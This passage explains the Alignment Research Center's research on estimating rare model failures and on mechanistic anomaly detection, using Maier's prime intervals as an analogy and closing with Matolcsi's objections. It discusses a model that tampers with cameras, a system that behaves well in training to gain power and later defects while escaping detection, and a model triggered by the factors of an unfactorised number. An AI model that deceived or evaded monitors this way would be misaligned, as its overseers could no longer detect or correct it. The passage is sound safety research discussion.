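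Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare steps and estimates the chance of each step given the one before. Its estimates were less biased than the older method's but more scattered. It still models the coordinates of the internal state as independent, and they trace some of its largest underestimates to that model's poor fit in the tails. Which method is better depends on how errors are scored. If underestimates are penalized heavily, the older method can score better because its errors are mostly overestimates.

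### Detecting an unusual reason for an output

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also hopes to use explanations to detect when a network produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show. Usually the cameras show the diamond because it is there, but they could also show it because someone has tampered with them. The model might predict identical images in both cases.

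The plan is to explain why the model does well on a set of trusted cases, then check whether that explanation also covers a new case. In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, Eric Neyman proposes finding the features of the internal state that account for the model's good performance, such as the product of three neurons' values, and looking for unusual values of those features only. Looking for any unusual internal state would be simpler, but a state can be unusual in ways that don't affect the output.

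David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that anyone can separate tampering from harmless novelty. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he imagines a robber attacking the vault with a swarm of tiny robots and an AI system building its own swarm to defend the vault. The diamond stays in place, but the detector would probably raise a false alarm because nothing like this happened in the trusted cases. Matolcsi thinks even a new kind of drill might set it off, while his former colleagues expected false alarms only in stranger situations. He adds that the disagreement may not mean much while nobody has an algorithm to test.

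Deliberate deception could also escape detection. Suppose a system behaves well during training because this helps it gain power, and later behaves badly for the same reason. Matolcsi points out that comparing the reasons for the two behaviors might then reveal nothing unusual.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has considered another test for tampering: remove some of the AI system's actions and predict the camera images again. Removing half the actions of an honest guard might lead to a stolen diamond, but the cameras would still agree with one another. If the system had tampered with two cameras, removing half its actions might leave one showing the diamond and the other an empty vault. The test fails if the robber does the tampering, because removing half of an honest guard's actions could leave some cameras unprotected. In 2026 ARC said it had mostly set anomaly detection aside, and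 nobody there had turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture.

### Which checks would find a deviation as rare as Maier's?

Comparing an estimate with samples works well for finding an error that affects most cases, as with the 1,000 correlated numbers, but it is useless for Maier's intervals. Rows with a 3% shortage of primes start at multiples of a primorial with more than 400 digits, so an interval with a random starting point would fall in such a row less than once in 10^400 tries.

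Tracking a fixed list of correlations also fails if the correlations are averaged over all intervals. Maier's intervals are so rare that they contribute almost nothing to the mean, the variance or any other fixed moment of the prime count. To detect them, we would have to track how the count depends on the interval's position relative to multiples of the primorial. We would first have to think of that variable, just as we would have to think of the parity of the number of factors for g^8 + u^3.

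We could also check whether the errors are predictable, as Christiano and colleagues propose. On randomly chosen intervals, this check has the same weakness as sampling. It works on intervals next to multiples of a primorial, but we would choose those only if we already suspected the reason for the errors.

Of these four approaches, only the search for an argument finds Maier's intervals without prior knowledge of where they are. Maier deduced that they exist without observing one, which supports ARC's view that an argument can reveal rare behaviour that testing would miss. But the search has no natural stopping point. Nothing in an estimate made in 1980 would have shown that Maier's argument was missing.

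The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes building the explanation while the network trains. In the version ARC considers most useful, a second algorithm runs alongside training and records structure as it forms, taking about as long as the training. Even if this doubled the cost, ARC would consider the extra expense small compared with the harm of a catastrophe it could help avoid. No such algorithm exists yet for realistic networks.

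### How far the comparison with primes carries over

The primes show what kinds of mistakes to expect from presuming independence, but such mistakes are probably more common in trained networks. Suppose a neuron multiplies each of the 1,000 numbers from the earlier example, which have pairwise correlations of 0.01, by either +1 or −1 and then adds them. If the signs are random, the correlations mostly cancel and the variance of the total is typically within about 14 of 1,000, but if the signs are all the same, the variance is about 11,000.

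Training adjusts weights for their joint effect. If the small component shared by the 1,000 numbers is useful for the task, training will tend to line up the signs so that it adds up. Learning therefore normally produces large departures from independence. Among the primes, by contrast, independence is a good first guess for many questions, and number theorists have mostly had to correct it for divisibility.

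The primes also stay the same, so the correction that Hardy and Littlewood published in 1923 still applies, and mathematicians have tested it for a century. But each training run of a neural network produces new weights, so a correction that works for one network may not work for the next.

Training a neural network might select for behaviour that misleads the people checking it. The Alignment Research Center is willing to sample statistics about the world, such as how often users ask for help with homework, because nothing has optimised the world to fool anyone. It does not trust the network's weights in the same way, because training has optimised them to look good to people.

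Researchers can watch a neural network form, which they can't do with the primes, and ARC thinks this advantage may be essential. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method could learn more from the scrambled code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's structure were that well hidden in its weights, studying the weights only after training would be hopeless.

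A complete record of how something was made does not automatically explain it. Mathematicians had known the sieve of Eratosthenes, a one-sentence rule that generates all the primes, for more than two thousand years before Maier found his intervals. ARC is betting that structure is easier to record step by step, as training adds it, than to deduce afterwards. The primes give no direct evidence about this bet, since nobody had to discover their structure within a fixed budget.

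### Objections to the programme

The most detailed criticism is *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), the first of three posts that ARC recommends in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. Matolcsi says that people at ARC usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, and that his own estimate was much lower.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appear together in its training data, and the full reason lies in American history. Anyone explaining the network has to accept this as a brute fact. But if they may also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as one, the explanation is useless for safety. He saw no principled way to distinguish the two cases.

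An ARC researcher replied in the comments in 2026 that the group had changed its position. It now accepts brute facts only about the data, and aims to explain everything the network computes. Among facts about the data, it prefers simple ones, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", which a small set of weights can represent. The claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so no reasonable learning method would adopt it as a basic fact about the data.

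Matolcsi's second objection concerns how to divide the effort. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use all its resources to rediscover Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety. The ARC researcher replied that the current plan avoids this problem. Under this plan, a single explanation, roughly as long as the network's list of weights, would describe the structure that training has added, and the estimator would use extra computing time to handle unstructured details as they came up. The target is clearer than before, but reaching it requires a nearly complete account of the network.

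For rare events, the correlations may lie in the inputs. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi considers a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is at once extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts, independence gives a probability of 8 in a trillion for all three. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones. If the three properties always appeared together, the probability would be 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. By his account, ARC's position was that an estimate needs to reflect only the correlations the model has learned. Matolcsi finds that reasonable, but he thinks it makes the estimates much less useful for predicting ordinary misbehaviour.

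He also repeats an example from Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, in which a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of a certain 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Any test distribution we can write down gives those factors an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too small to guide training. Maier's intervals are about as rare, but we can write down where they start. We could recognise the factors if we saw them, but we have no practical way to produce them in advance. Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

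Other critics think the project is too ambitious. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* wanted the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to put less weight on a universal theory and more on testing the assumptions behind statistical analyses of models. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda so far. ARC had argued in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* that whatever blocks its plans would probably also block mechanistic interpretability, the wider effort to understand networks from their internal workings.

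The 2026 reply to Matolcsi also commits ARC to a testable claim. For a chess program facing a particular opponent, it should be possible to calculate from the programs themselves how much losing the queen reduces the chance of winning, more accurately than by playing a set of test games. Chess has exact rules and involves no data from the outside world, so ARC could not blame a failure there on brute facts.
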